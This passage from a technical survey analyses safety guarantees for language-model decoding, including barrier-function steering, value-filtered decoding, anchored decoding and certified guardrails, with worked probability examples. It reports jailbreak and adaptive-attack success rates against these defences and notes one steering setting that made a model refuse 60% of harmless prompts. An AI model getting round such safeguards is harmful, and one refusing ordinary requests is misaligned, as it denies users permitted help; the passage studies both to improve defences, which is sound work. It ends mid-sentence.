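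The theorem makes two local assumptions. The first is that the barrier functions have continuous derivatives, as the chosen networks do. The second is that the hidden state moves smoothly over one step and the difference xₜ − xₜ₋₁ approximates this movement well. Under these assumptions, a non-negative H keeps at least e^(−η) of its value after one step, and a violation shrinks to at most e^(−η) of its size. For η = 0.1, this factor is about 0.9.

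The proof considers a path along which the condition holds at every moment, but the algorithm evaluates the gradient only once, at xₜ, and then moves in a straight line from xₜ₋₁. For example, in one dimension, let h(x) = 1 − x², so that the safe set runs from −1 to 1, and let η = 1. At x = 0 the gradient is zero, so the condition permits any velocity. A controller that kept checking the condition would be limited to an outward speed of about 0.11 at x = 0.9. But a single step of 5 from x = 0 satisfies the condition there and lands at x = 5, where h = −24.

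A newly drawn token causes a jump of this kind. The model then processes the longer prefix and reaches a new hidden state that depends on the token. The correction u changes the token probabilities but does not choose the next hidden state. Suppose that after the correction, one token has a 60% probability and leads to a barrier value of 0.5, while another has a 40% probability and leads to −0.5. Both outcomes are compatible with the theorem, because its condition involves only xₜ and xₜ₋₁, which the algorithm knew before the draw. If the second token is drawn, the next correction can repair the hidden state, but the token is already part of the text.

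A bound over many tokens would need a limit on how far the barrier value falls on average when the model samples a token. The martingale argument could then turn that limit into a bound on the risk over the whole trajectory. The limit would have to hold for every prefix, because the hidden state at one layer does not determine the next one. Tran and colleagues do not provide such a limit, and they state that their method offers no worst-case guarantee for text.

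A decoder could also test a hidden-state barrier before sampling a token, but it would have to run the model once for each candidate token and check the resulting hidden state. This would give the same guarantee as CBF-LLM but take much longer than BarrierSteer's 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token.

### How BarrierSteer performed

Tran and colleagues tested the method on four models with HarmBench, a collection of 400 harmful behaviours and of methods for eliciting them. They trained the barriers on 320 behaviours and tested them on the other 80. The test used ten attacks. Nine of these, including jailbreaks written by people and prompts that a program optimises against the model, also supplied training data. The tenth, an adaptive attack that optimises its prompts against the defended model, appeared only in the test. Another model classified the answers as harmful or not.

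| Model | Success of nine attacks, undefended | With BarrierSteer | Success of adaptive attack, undefended | With BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 19.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 24.8% |

These are averages over five training runs, and the adaptive result for Gemma varied widely, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The share of harmless prompts that the models refused rose by 0.6 to 4 points. Three models' scores on school mathematics problems changed by no more than two points, but Qwen's fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. The paper reports a steering strength of 0.01 for these results, but they match the results it lists for 0.1 for every model except Qwen. At 0.1, Qwen refused 60% of the harmless prompts.

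The published algorithm samples the next token, but the tests use greedy decoding, so they measure only how often the single most probable continuation is harmful. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, repeated sampling produced harmful answers to far more requests than greedy decoding did. A success rate near zero in the table therefore doesn't rule out a considerable risk when the decoder samples.

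Karnik and Bansal (2025) explicitly assume greedy decoding in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*. Their method, BRT-Align, trains a network to forecast the lowest safety score that the rest of the text will reach. When the forecast is zero or below, they call a harmful completion inevitable and adjust the hidden state to raise the forecast. Calling it inevitable is justified only because greedy decoding leaves one possible continuation. Under sampling, the same prefix can lead to harmful or harmless text, so a forecast would have to be a probability.

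### Treating the depth of the network as time

Some methods apply control theory inside the computation of a single token. Silvestre, Abella and Tabuada (2025), in *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue*, replace the model's stack of layers with a continuous process in which time represents depth in the network. The state has one vector for each token in the prefix, and attention makes these vectors influence each other as the process runs. The controller can change only the first token's vector. The barrier function is a threshold minus the toxicity that a classifier estimates from the last token's vector.

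The push affects the barrier indirectly, by moving the first vector, whose position affects the velocity of the last one. The controller can therefore change the barrier value's acceleration, but not its present rate of change. Silvestre and colleagues prove that control of the first token alone is enough to make any function that meets mild assumptions a control barrier function. This guarantees that a permissible input exists, which CBF-LLM does not prove. The result holds for almost all attention weights at any given state, but the exceptional weights can differ from state to state, so one has to check the condition for each model. The push may also have to be arbitrarily large.

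The number of tokens stays fixed during a run through the layers, and the decoder samples the next token after the run ends. That token adds a vector and starts a new run. The theorem requires each run to start inside the safe set, but the previous run does not ensure this for every token the decoder might sample.

Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, strengthen the method so that the barrier value h keeps a minimum distance ε from zero. They use a barrier Lyapunov function, for example

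V(h) = ln(h / (h − ε))

which grows without limit as h falls towards ε. They also choose a target level h_c above ε. Whenever h is below h_c, the controller has to bring V back towards V(h_c) at an exponential rate. V therefore never exceeds the larger of its starting value and V(h_c). Since V falls as h rises, this gives a floor:

h(t) ≥ min{h(0), h_c}

With ε = 0.1 and h_c = 0.3, a run that starts at h = 0.2 never drops below 0.2, and a run that starts at h = 0.45 never drops below 0.3. These lower bounds hold only if h is not falling too fast at the start and the state stays in a region where the controller can influence the classifier's reading, which excludes areas near points where the classifier's gradient vanishes.

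Singh and colleagues write that "causal masking and sampling-based decoding of deployed LLMs are not modelled", and that their guarantees concern the idealised model and its score. Their robustness result does not extend these guarantees to sampled text, because it covers only limited errors in the push on the first token, and sampling a token changes the sequence itself.

Singh and colleagues' guarantee sometimes failed in their simulation, even without random draws. The simulation has a single attention head and two tokens, each a point on a circle. Over 150 runs, the median closest approach to zero was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for the earlier filter. But two runs (1.3%) fell below the margin of 0.1, which the theorem rules out. Singh and colleagues suspect that the simulation's finite time steps are the cause, since the theorem assumes a controller that reacts at every instant. The larger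 margin also took about 56 times as much control effort.

### A guarantee in probability, and going back

Cheng, Baroni and Alonso, in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, also treat the computation of each token as a path through the model's hidden layers. They assume that a meaning such as toxicity corresponds to a direction in activation space, and shift the activations away from regions with undesired meanings. Their guarantee, which they describe as holding "in-probability", covers the activations' path for a single token. Bounding the risk for a whole text requires a further step, because the failure probabilities accumulate across tokens. If each path had at most a 0.1% probability of entering a forbidden region, whatever the text so far, the bound for 500 tokens would be 39%. This bound would apply only to the activations, and sampling from acceptable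 activations can still produce an undesired token.

*RBCBF*, a decoding method named for rollback and control barrier functions, treats a final violation as the result of risk that has built up along the prefix, the text so far. It uses this build-up to decide how far back to go, deletes the tokens after that point, and generates again with altered next-token probabilities. Sampling is still random, but the decoder can undo a bad draw as long as no reader has seen the text and no program has acted on it.

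The probability of repeated violations depends heavily on where the decoder restarts. Suppose it returns to a point from which 20% of continuations end in a violation, and makes up to three attempts. If it recognises every violation, all three attempts fail with a probability of 0.8%. If it goes back only a few words, to a point from which 95% of continuations end in a violation, that probability rises to 86%. RBCBF is designed to avoid such repeated violations, and in jailbreak experiments it reduced both harmful responses and recurrences compared with earlier rollback methods. However, a risk score that helps to choose a restart point need not equal the trajectory violation probability, and turning it into a bound would require proving how the two are related.

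### Leaving the safe set and misjudging it

All these methods use a learned score in place of the harm they are meant to prevent. A violation can therefore come about in two ways: the barrier value falls below zero, or the text becomes harmful while the barrier value stays non-negative. This gives

P(violation) ≤ P(barrier exit) + P(violation without barrier exit)

where both probabilities refer to the whole horizon. The proof splits the violations into those with and those without a barrier exit. The first group cannot be more probable than a barrier exit itself.

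CBF-LLM makes the first term zero if it tests every token and at least one always passes. Methods that steer hidden states do not bound this term for sampled text. Invariance theorems cannot reduce the second term, which we call barrier error, because they concern only the sign of the barrier.

The outputs of CBF-LLM contain examples of barrier error. With α = 0, the filter let through a text that tells a young researcher, "The world is too great and your work is too tiny." Miyaoka and Inoue count all the filtered texts as positive, as the classifier did. In the 2025 tests they also had another language model, GPT-5-mini, rate how positive the texts were from 0 to 1. The average rose from 0.24 without the filter to between 0.35 and 0.39 for values of α from 0 to 0.8. The classifier and GPT-5-mini clearly measure different things, though these ratings don't give an error rate.

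In one experiment, BarrierSteer's effectiveness depended on the quality of the barrier. Tran and colleagues trained a separate neural-network barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm and merged them, which reduced the share of harmful answers from Qwen2-1.5B from 22.8% to 0.9%. With linear classifiers instead of neural networks, the share was 2.9%. The theorem applies equally to both, so it does not account for the threefold difference.

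The training method itself causes some barrier errors. Tran and colleagues label each response as safe or unsafe and give that label to every hidden state in it. A single prefix can lead to both safe and unsafe responses, so similar hidden states can have opposite labels. If both kinds of mistake have equal weight, the training loss is smallest when the barrier is non-negative wherever fewer than half of the labels are unsafe, so a state that leads to harm 40% of the time would count as safe.

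The risk from errors in the barrier also accumulates with length, even if the score never becomes negative. Filtering can make the harmful texts that the barrier misses more likely, because rescaling the remaining probabilities raises the probability of every text that survives. If the filter removes half of the probability at each of ten steps, a text that survives all ten becomes 1,024 times as likely as under the unfiltered model. An error rate measured on ordinary text may therefore not hold for filtered text.

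These papers bound the error of a score only when a smooth classifier substitutes for one that is not smooth. Singh and colleagues need a smooth classifier, and many practical ones are not. They show that if the substitute never differs from the original by more than 0.05, a margin of 0.1 on the substitute leaves a margin of at least 0.05 on the original. No such maximum is known for the difference between a classifier's score and actual harm, and an attacker can search for the prompts where that difference is largest. The adaptive attack on BarrierSteer may have succeeded in this way, or by driving the barrier value below zero faster than the steering could correct it. Determining which happened would require recording the barrier values during each successful attack, because the published success rates do not separate the two.

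## Can decoding hold a whole text to a risk target?

The barrier functions described so far rate the current text or hidden state. To control the risk of the whole text, a decoder needs a score that also accounts for what the model may still write. The ideal score is q, the probability, given the prefix, that the finished text will contain a violation. A decoder with the exact value of q could make every text safe at any length. Nobody can calculate q for a real model, so practical methods estimate it, keep the model close to a safer one, or test the model and its safeguards together on sample prompts.

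### The probability of an eventual violation

Under ordinary sampling, q is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after the next token equals its current value. This follows from the law of total probability, since every continuation passes through exactly one next token. In the earlier example of three random digits, exactly one of which must be a 1, q starts at 5/8. It then moves to 1/2 if the first digit is 0 or 3/4 if the first digit is 1, which average to 5/8.

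q is a valid score with c = 0. It is also the smallest one, because Ville's inequality can start from any prefix, so every other valid score is at least as large as q at every prefix. Finding a tighter barrier therefore means finding a better estimate of q.

Calculating the risk exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all harmful texts. As Nazeri and colleagues point out, the number of possible texts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the length. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a length of 200 tokens, that is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ texts.

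### Filtering tokens by their value

It is convenient to work with the value V = 1 − q, the probability that the finished text will be safe. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, choose a threshold c and allow only tokens that keep the value at or above it:

new probability of v = p(v) / Z if V(prefix + v) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Z is the total probability of the tokens that pass. V always refers to the model's ordinary, unfiltered sampling. The rule resembles CBF-LLM, but its threshold stays fixed, and its score is a forecast for the finished text.

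Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering never lowers the probability of a safe text. Their proof works backwards from the finished text, which has a value of 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, under either decoder. One token earlier, the filter removes only tokens with values below c. Removing the lowest values never lowers the average, so the average value of the remaining tokens is at least V. Repeating the argument for each earlier token gives the result for the whole text. Since every permitted token has a value of at least c, the filtered decoder also finishes safely with probability at least c from every prefix it reaches.

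With exact values, we can prove much more than this floor. Suppose the text has a length limit, and c is above 0 and no greater than the value at the start.

1. The present value is the average of the next values, so at least one token has a value no lower than the present one. Some token therefore always passes the filter.
2. Every prefix the decoder reaches then has a value of at least c.
3. A finished text has a value of 0 or 1. Since c is above 0, the value must be 1.

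Every finished text is therefore safe, however small c is and however long the text becomes, so risk does not accumulate. The argument also settles whether a permissible token always exists, which CBF-LLM leaves open.

In this ideal case, c affects only how early the decoder intervenes and which safe texts survive. The three-digit example shows the difference:

| Safe text | Ordinary sampling, keeping only safe texts | Filter with c = 1/4 | Filter with c = 3/8 |
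|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 100 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

A first digit of 1 lowers the value from 3/8 to 1/4. The stricter filter blocks that digit, which rules out a safe text, while the looser filter allows it and blocks a second 1 later. Neither filter reproduces the proportions of ordinary sampling. To reproduce them, the decoder would have to multiply each token's probability by the value after that token divided by the current value.

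### What Ville's inequality bounds here

Einbinder and colleagues want to leave safe texts alone as far as possible, because any change may make an answer less helpful or less fluent. They call an intervention unnecessary if the unfiltered text would have ended safely even though its value dipped below c on the way. For a prompt with starting value p, they prove that

probability that a safe text ever dips below c ≤ c(1 − p) / ((1 − c)p)

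The proof compares how probable a prefix is among texts that end unsafely and among texts that end safely. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of these two probabilities is

S = (1 − V)/V · p/(1 − p)

S starts at 1. Among texts that end safely, it is a non-negative martingale, because averaging the ratio over the next token adds up the next-token probabilities of the unsafe texts, which sum to 1. The value is below c exactly when S is above (1 − c)p / (c(1 − p)). By Ville's inequality, the chance that S ever rises above this threshold in a text that ends safely is at most c(1 − p) / ((1 − c)p).

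For a prompt with p = 0.9, the bound is 1.2% at c = 0.1, 11% at c = 0.5 and 100% at c = 0.9. These figures concern only texts that would have been safe anyway, so they are not violation probabilities. With exact values, the filter lets through no unsafe text at any of the three thresholds.

### How the filter performed with estimated values

In practice, Einbinder and colleagues estimate the value with a small neural network that takes the model's hidden state as input. They trained it on 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled responses each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled every response as safe or unsafe. On a balanced sample of 280 responses, its labels matched the researchers' own 91.4% of the time.

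The decoder draws one token and keeps it if its estimated value is at least c. Otherwise it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes. If none passes, it falls back on the candidate with the highest estimate. The tests used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and prompts from three collections for safety research, HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. On HH-RLHF, the unfiltered model gave harmless answers to 84% of the prompts. The filter produced these results:

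| Target for unnecessary interventions | Texts left unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | Texts with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 68.0% |

An answer counts as helpful here if it does what the user asked, even if the request was harmful, so refusing harmful requests lowers measured helpfulness. The standard errors are between 1.4 and 2.7 percentage points for harmlessness and about 3.5 for helpfulness.

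Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with three other ways of using the same estimates. Controlled decoding multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), where λ sets the strength. ARGS takes the token with the highest weighted sum of probability and value, and CARDS accepts or rejects candidates at random according to their value. All three changed every text, while the filter stayed much closer to the unfiltered model's answers for the same level of safety. In a direct comparison on PKU-SafeRLHF, 93.5% of the filter's answers were harmless, compared with 79.5% for controlled decoding. The gap was 3 points on HH-RLHF and 4 on BeaverTails. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, the filter had no advantage in the trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

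### How estimation errors bring the risk back

With exact values, any positive threshold would be enough, and the harmless share would be 100% in every row of the table, apart from texts with a fallback. But even the strictest filters left 4% of the texts harmful, and the harmless share depended strongly on the threshold. Both are signs of errors in the estimates. A token that makes a safe ending impossible has a value of 0, so it passes the filter only if its estimate is too high by at least the threshold c. A higher threshold therefore protects against larger errors.

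These errors restore the accumulation of risk over the text. By the argument above, a text can end unsafely only if the decoder at some point draws a token whose true value is below c. If the chance of such a draw is at most m at every step, whatever came before, then

risk over n tokens ≤ 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

For m = 0.01%, the bound is 4.9% over 500 tokens and 39% over 5,000. The true risk may be much lower, because one wrong draw does not necessarily make the text unsafe. If the token's true value is just below c, most continuations may still be safe, and later filtering can steer the text back toward them. But the method gives no general bound on m, because m depends on how often the network's estimates are wrong for the prefixes that the filter produces.

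The estimator can also mistakenly reject good tokens, and then the theorem that filtering never lowers safety no longer applies. In an example from Einbinder and colleagues, a user asked how to make Molotov cocktails. The unfiltered model declined and turned to the history of the name, while the filtered text began to describe the device.

Errors in the network's estimates let unsafe text through only when they cause it to rank a bad prefix above a good one. The estimated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 20 percentage points on average. Part of this gap comes from the training, which weights unsafe responses at 0.7 and safe ones at 0.3. This weighting alone would turn a true value of 0.9 into an estimate of about 0.79. But if the estimate always rose with the true value, a threshold on one would correspond to a different threshold on the other, and every finished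 text would still be safe. In the tests, the network scored a safe response above an unsafe one in about 94% to 96% of pairs.

Einbinder and colleagues argue that a hard threshold is robust to estimation errors. If no estimate is off by more than η, the filter can wrongly keep or remove only tokens whose true values are within η of c. In controlled decoding, errors affect the weight of every token. With λ = 10 and η = 0.1, they can shift up to 46% of the probability from some tokens to others. The filter loses this advantage when many tokens have values close to c. The researchers tested their claim by adding random noise to the estimates, with a standard deviation of up to twice the estimates' own variation within a text. The filter produced more harmless answers than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons, including the three without added noise. At the highest noise level, its share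 of harmless answers on PKU-SafeRLHF still fell from 93.5% to 87.5%.

### What calibration restores

Replacing V with an estimate also breaks the proof of the bound on unnecessary interventions, because S may no longer be a martingale. Einbinder and colleagues recover a bound by conformal calibration, which chooses a threshold from held-out examples without assuming that the model behind the scores is correct. They generate texts without the filter, keep the safe ones, and record the lowest estimated value in each. They then choose the highest threshold at which the filter would have disturbed no more than a permitted number of these texts, which is 42 for 860 safe texts and a target of 5%. The probability that the filter disturbs a new safe text is then at most 5%, provided the new text comes from the same distribution as the calibration texts. In the experiments, the measured rate followed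 the target closely.

Calibration limits unnecessary interventions to 5% even if the estimator is useless. If the network gave every text random scores unrelated to its content, the limit would still hold, but the filter would intervene on only about 5% of the unsafe texts too, and the replacements would be no safer than before. The calibration set contains only safe texts, so it can't be used to estimate how often an unsafe text passes. Calibration therefore restores the limit on unnecessary interventions, but not the floor c or the guarantee that every finished text is safe.

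### Staying close to a trusted model

A decoder can also limit the risk without estimating any values, if there is a second model that rarely commits the violation. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to stop language models from reproducing copyrighted books. It combines a capable "risky" model, which may have been trained on such books, with a weaker "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the decoder stays as close as possible to the risky model without moving too far from the safe one.

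The version with the strongest guarantee limits the ratio between probabilities. No token may be more than e^k times as probable as it is under the safe model, where k is the token's allowance. Let k = ln 2, so that no probability may more than double:

| Next token | Risky model | Safe model | Highest permitted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the memorised word | 90% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| a second word | 8% | 60% | no effective limit | 64% |
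| a third word | 2% | 30% | 60% | 16% |

The decoder cuts the memorised word's probability to 20% and divides the remaining 80% between the other two words in the risky model's ratio of four to one.

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the ratios multiply and the allowances add up. If the allowances sum to at most K, no text is more than e^K times as probable as under the safe model. Adding up over all texts that contain a violation gives

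P(violation) ≤ e^K · P(violation under the safe model)

This bound covers the whole text, needs no classifier, and holds for every kind of event, including ones nobody thought of in advance.

Suppose that the safe model would reproduce a protected passage in one text out of a billion, and that a risk of one in a million is acceptable. K can then be at most ln 1000, or about 6.9. Spread evenly over the text, this budget gives the following allowances:

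| Length in tokens | Allowance per token | Largest permitted increase in a token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.0345 | 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.00345 | 0.35% |
| 20,000 | 0.000345 | 0.035% |

The decoder has to stay closer to the weaker model as the text gets longer. If it kept the allowance of 0.0345 per token for 2,000 tokens, K would be 69 and the factor e^K would be 10³⁰, which makes the bound vacuous. The table understates the problem because the safe model's own risk usually grows with length, which leaves a smaller budget for the same target.

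He and colleagues use the budget more efficiently by passing what one token leaves unused to later tokens. This helps because a token uses almost none of the budget where the two models agree. A prompt that the risky model appears to have memorised starts with a debt, since copying tends to begin early in a text. Neither rule increases the total budget.

Their main method limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of the largest ratio. This divergence also adds up over tokens, but it is an average, so the factor e^K no longer applies. In the example above, a divergence limit of 6.9 would allow the passage to be reproduced with a probability of up to 36.5%, while the same limit on the ratio version guarantees at most one in a million. The average can stay low even if a few texts are much more likely than under the safe model, because most texts add almost nothing to it. He and colleagues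 prefer the average version because they consider a worst-case limit too restrictive for copyright, where courts look at substantial similarity.

They tested the method on passages from 16 copyrighted novels with six pairs of models, including Llama 3.1 70B paired with a safe model with 1.8 billion parameters. Among the settings that removed at least 75% of the excess copying, the best reached a fluency of 4.02 out of 5, and 53% of the factual claims in its generated biographies were correct. The safe model alone reached 3.0 and 9%, and the strongest competing method reached 3.77 and 44%. Decoding took about 1.1 times as long as with the large model alone.

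The bound is too loose to explain these results. The allowances ranged from 0.1 to 20 per token for texts of up to 200 tokens, so the total budget K ranged from 20 to 4,000. Even under the ratio version, a budget of 20 would let the risk grow by a factor of almost 500 million. The method works in practice because the two models disagree most where the larger one reproduces a memorised passage, and the limit takes effect at exactly those tokens.

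He and colleagues suggest using the same approach for privacy, code safety and compliance with policies. This would require a reference model with a very low probability of the relevant violation, because the combined decoder inherits that model's risk. For copying, leaving the books out of the training data largely achieves this. A model trained on openly licensed text may still produce insults or dangerous advice, so it would be a poor reference for those harms.

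### Certifying the guarded system as a whole

If per-token guarantees are too weak or depend on unknown values, one can treat the model and its safeguards as a single system and certify it by measuring how often its finished texts fail. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) combines such a certificate with a decoder that checks text during generation. The decoder splits the text into claims, which end at points such as a full stop or a new line, and a guardrail model classifies each claim as safe or harmful. If a claim is classified as harmful, the decoder deletes it and samples a replacement. After too many failed attempts, it perturbs the model's stored internal state to produce more varied continuations.

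To certify the system, Kang and colleagues run it on a set of calibration prompts and average the risk that the guardrail assigns to the finished texts. They add a margin for chance, which depends on the number of prompts and on a permitted error probability δ. With 500 prompts, an average risk of 2% and δ = 5%, their formula gives an upper bound of just under 4%. The bound applies to whole texts, so it includes any accumulation of risk over the tokens. However, the certificate does not cover much longer texts that users may request later.

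The proof bounds the *average* risk over prompts and sampled texts, and the probability 1 − δ refers to the random choice of the calibration data. The theorem's wording suggests instead that a single output has a risk below the bound with probability 1 − δ. Suppose δ is 5%, and 10% of the outputs have a risk of 1 while the rest have none. With enough calibration data, the bound could be 11%, which is correct for the average. But 10% of individual outputs would exceed it, twice as many as the wording seems to allow. The certificate also does not guarantee a low risk for any particular prompt, since the average can be low even if a few prompts have a very high risk.

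The certificate applies to the guardrail's score, and the decoder uses a guardrail to reject text until it passes. If the same classifier is used for scoring and rejection, a low score partly reflects the selection, and texts it misclassifies as safe also count as safe in the certificate. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends on the classifier's quality and that new kinds of prompts or attacks may invalidate it.

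They tested the system with two Llama-3.1 models on harmful requests from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, adding text that a program had optimised to break the models' safeguards. Of the six methods compared, the system had the lowest average risk and the lowest certified bound. The procedure can also select settings to meet a target risk. With a target of 10%, every setting it selected had a measured risk below the target. The system took about 7 seconds per answer, or less than 5 with stored intermediate results, while generating ten answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds.

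Another of their theorems is false. It states that, without the disturbance step, the decoder produces each text with the same probability as ordinary sampling would if all unsafe texts were discarded. The three-digit example is a counterexample if each digit counts as a claim and the guardrail rejects any prefix with two 1s and any finished text with none. The decoder then produces 100 half of the time and 010 and 001 a quarter of the time each, whereas under the theorem each would appear a third of the time. The proof overlooks that resampling divides the probability of an accepted claim by the total probability of all acceptable claims at that point, and that this total differs from one prefix to another.

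Because of the same gap, the decoder can get stuck at a prefix that passes the guardrail even though every possible next claim fails. Resampling only the latest claim then never succeeds. RBCBF avoids some of these dead ends by choosing how far back to go, and a filter with exact values would never reach one. The certificate remains valid even though the theorem is false, because calibration measures the distribution of texts the decoder actually produces.

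## How does temperature change the risk at each token?

Certificates like that of Kang and colleagues give the risk measured on texts from one decoder. A new temperature changes the probability of every token, so the measured risk no longer applies. The risk of a rare violation can change greatly, since raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 can make a one-in-a-million token a hundred times as likely. In tests on safety-trained models, average failure rates have changed much less than that, partly because the most likely answer to some prompts is itself a violation, and a lower temperature makes that answer more likely.

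### One safe token and one unsafe token

Suppose the decoder has only two tokens to choose from, and the safe one's score is higher than the unsafe one's by g. Dividing both scores by the temperature T turns the gap into g/T, and softmax gives

probability of the unsafe token = 1 / (1 + e^(g/T))

Let ε be this probability at temperature 1. If ε is small, e^g is about 1/ε, so at temperature T the unsafe token has a probability of about

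ε^(1/T)

A risk of one in a million at temperature 1 corresponds to a score gap of 13.8. If every step of a 1,000-token text carries the same hazard, the formula gives these risks:

| Temperature | Risk per token | Risk over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10⁻¹² | 1 in a billion |
| 0.7 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 in a million |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 10⁻⁴ | 9.5% |
| 2 | 10⁻³ | 63% |

The effect is weaker for common violations. A risk of 1% per token rises to 4.5% at a temperature of 1.5, a factor of 4.5 instead of 100. Temperature also changes which prefixes the decoder reaches, each with its own hazard, and the last column does not include this effect.

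La Rosa (2026) reports in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* that the usual default temperatures lie between 0.6 and 1.0, so most systems fall in the middle row of this table or the rows above it.

### A vocabulary of many thousands of tokens

With more than two tokens, the temperature raises each token's original probability to the power 1/T, as Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, write it, and softmax rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The risk then also depends on how many tokens share the probability. If m equally likely unsafe tokens have a total probability of ε, and n equally likely safe tokens have the rest, the ratio of unsafe to safe probability at temperature T is

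(m/n)^(1 − 1/T) · (ε / (1 − ε))^(1/T)

For ε = 10⁻⁶, this gives:

| Unsafe tokens | Safe tokens | Risk per token at T = 0.7 | At T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total risk at temperature 1 is the same in all three rows, so it does not determine the risk at another temperature. As T grows, the ratio approaches m/n, because all tokens become equally likely.

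The same formula explains why some models produce nonsense at high temperatures. Suppose one sensible token has a probability of 99% and 100,000 others share the remaining 1% equally. The chance of drawing one of the others is 0.001% at a temperature of 0.7, but 29% at 1.3 and 68% at 1.5. In practice, unlikely tokens don't share probability so equally, and models differ in how much they assign to them in total. La Rosa ran thirteen open-weight models without truncation on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that requires reasoning. Between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy, while the other seven lost at most 10. The six more often ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, but they did not give more wrong answers.

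A high temperature can lower the rate of harmful answers measured in a safety test just by garbling the text, since garbled text rarely contains usable instructions.

### Cutting off the tail

Softmax gives every token some probability, which has the same effect as unbounded noise in a control system. If the vocabulary contains an unsafe token, the hazard is therefore positive at every temperature above zero. Truncation sets the probabilities in the tail to zero, so the hazard at a step is exactly zero if all unsafe tokens fall below the cut. Besides top-k and top-p sampling, many decoders offer min-p sampling, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the largest one. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) also describes ε-sampling, which keeps only tokens above a fixed probability.

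Temperature can change which tokens truncation removes. Top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, since dividing the scores by T does not change their order. For top-p and min-p, La Rosa notes, the result can depend on whether the decoder applies the temperature before or after truncation. Suppose min-p uses a fraction of 0.05, the most likely token has a probability of 80%, and an unsafe token has 1%. The unsafe token has 0.0125 times the top token's probability, which is below 0.05, so min-p removes it. But if the decoder first applies a temperature of 2, this ratio becomes the square root of 0.0125, or about 0.11, and min-p keeps the unsafe token. The widely used program llama.cpp truncates first by default, while the Transformers library applies the temperature first, so the same settings can remove an unsafe token in one and keep it in the other.

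Even truncation that removes tokens in the right order can leave some risk, because a harmful text can consist entirely of likely tokens. Suppose a model starts its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 94% of the time and with "Sure" 6% of the time. Suppose also that after "Sure", each token of the harmful answer is the most likely next token. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps both openings, because the refusal alone has a probability below 95%. Once the model samples "Sure", no truncation rule removes any of the tokens that follow. If the refusal had a probability of 95%, the same top-p rule would remove "Sure" and make the harmful answer impossible. A tiny shift in the model's probabilities can therefore move the risk from 0% to about 5%.

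Truncation can also remove the safe tokens. If an unsafe token has a probability of 90% and the top-p threshold is 0.9, it is the only token left, so the decoder always draws it. Chen and Wang analyse this effect in models that get stuck repeating a passage. Without truncation, the model always has some chance of leaving the loop at any temperature above zero. Under top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, the model cannot leave once every token in the loop has a probability of at least 90%, or 82.3% if the decoder first applies a temperature of 0.7. Chen and Wang fed repeated passages to eleven open models and found that, under this top-p setting, the models could no longer leave 71% to 100% of the loops during the last ten repetitions. Repetition is not usually a safety violation, but the same calculation applies to any unsafe continuation.

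### When the likely answer is the violation

If the unsafe token has the highest score, the gap g is negative. Lowering the temperature then increases the risk instead of reducing it, and greedy decoding always picks the unsafe token. For example, if an unsafe token has a probability of 60% at temperature 1 against a single safe alternative, its probability is 69% at temperature 0.5 and 55% at temperature 2.

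This can happen even when most sampled answers are safe. Suppose one opening leads to a harmful answer and has a probability of 40%, and six different openings lead to safe answers and have 10% each:

| Decoding | Risk of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| greedy | 100% |
| temperature 0.5 | 73% |
| temperature 0.7 | 55% |
| temperature 1 | 40% |
| temperature 2 | 25% |

At temperature 1, six out of ten answers are safe, but the most likely opening is harmful. Lowering the temperature makes a model more predictable, which is safer only for prompts where its most likely answer is safe. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests. For those requests, a temperature close to zero makes harm almost certain.

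### How refusals change with temperature

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests. Each model answered each request five times at four temperatures, without truncation. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen counts a request as flipping if its five answers at one temperature do not all get the same label. The share of requests that flipped was:

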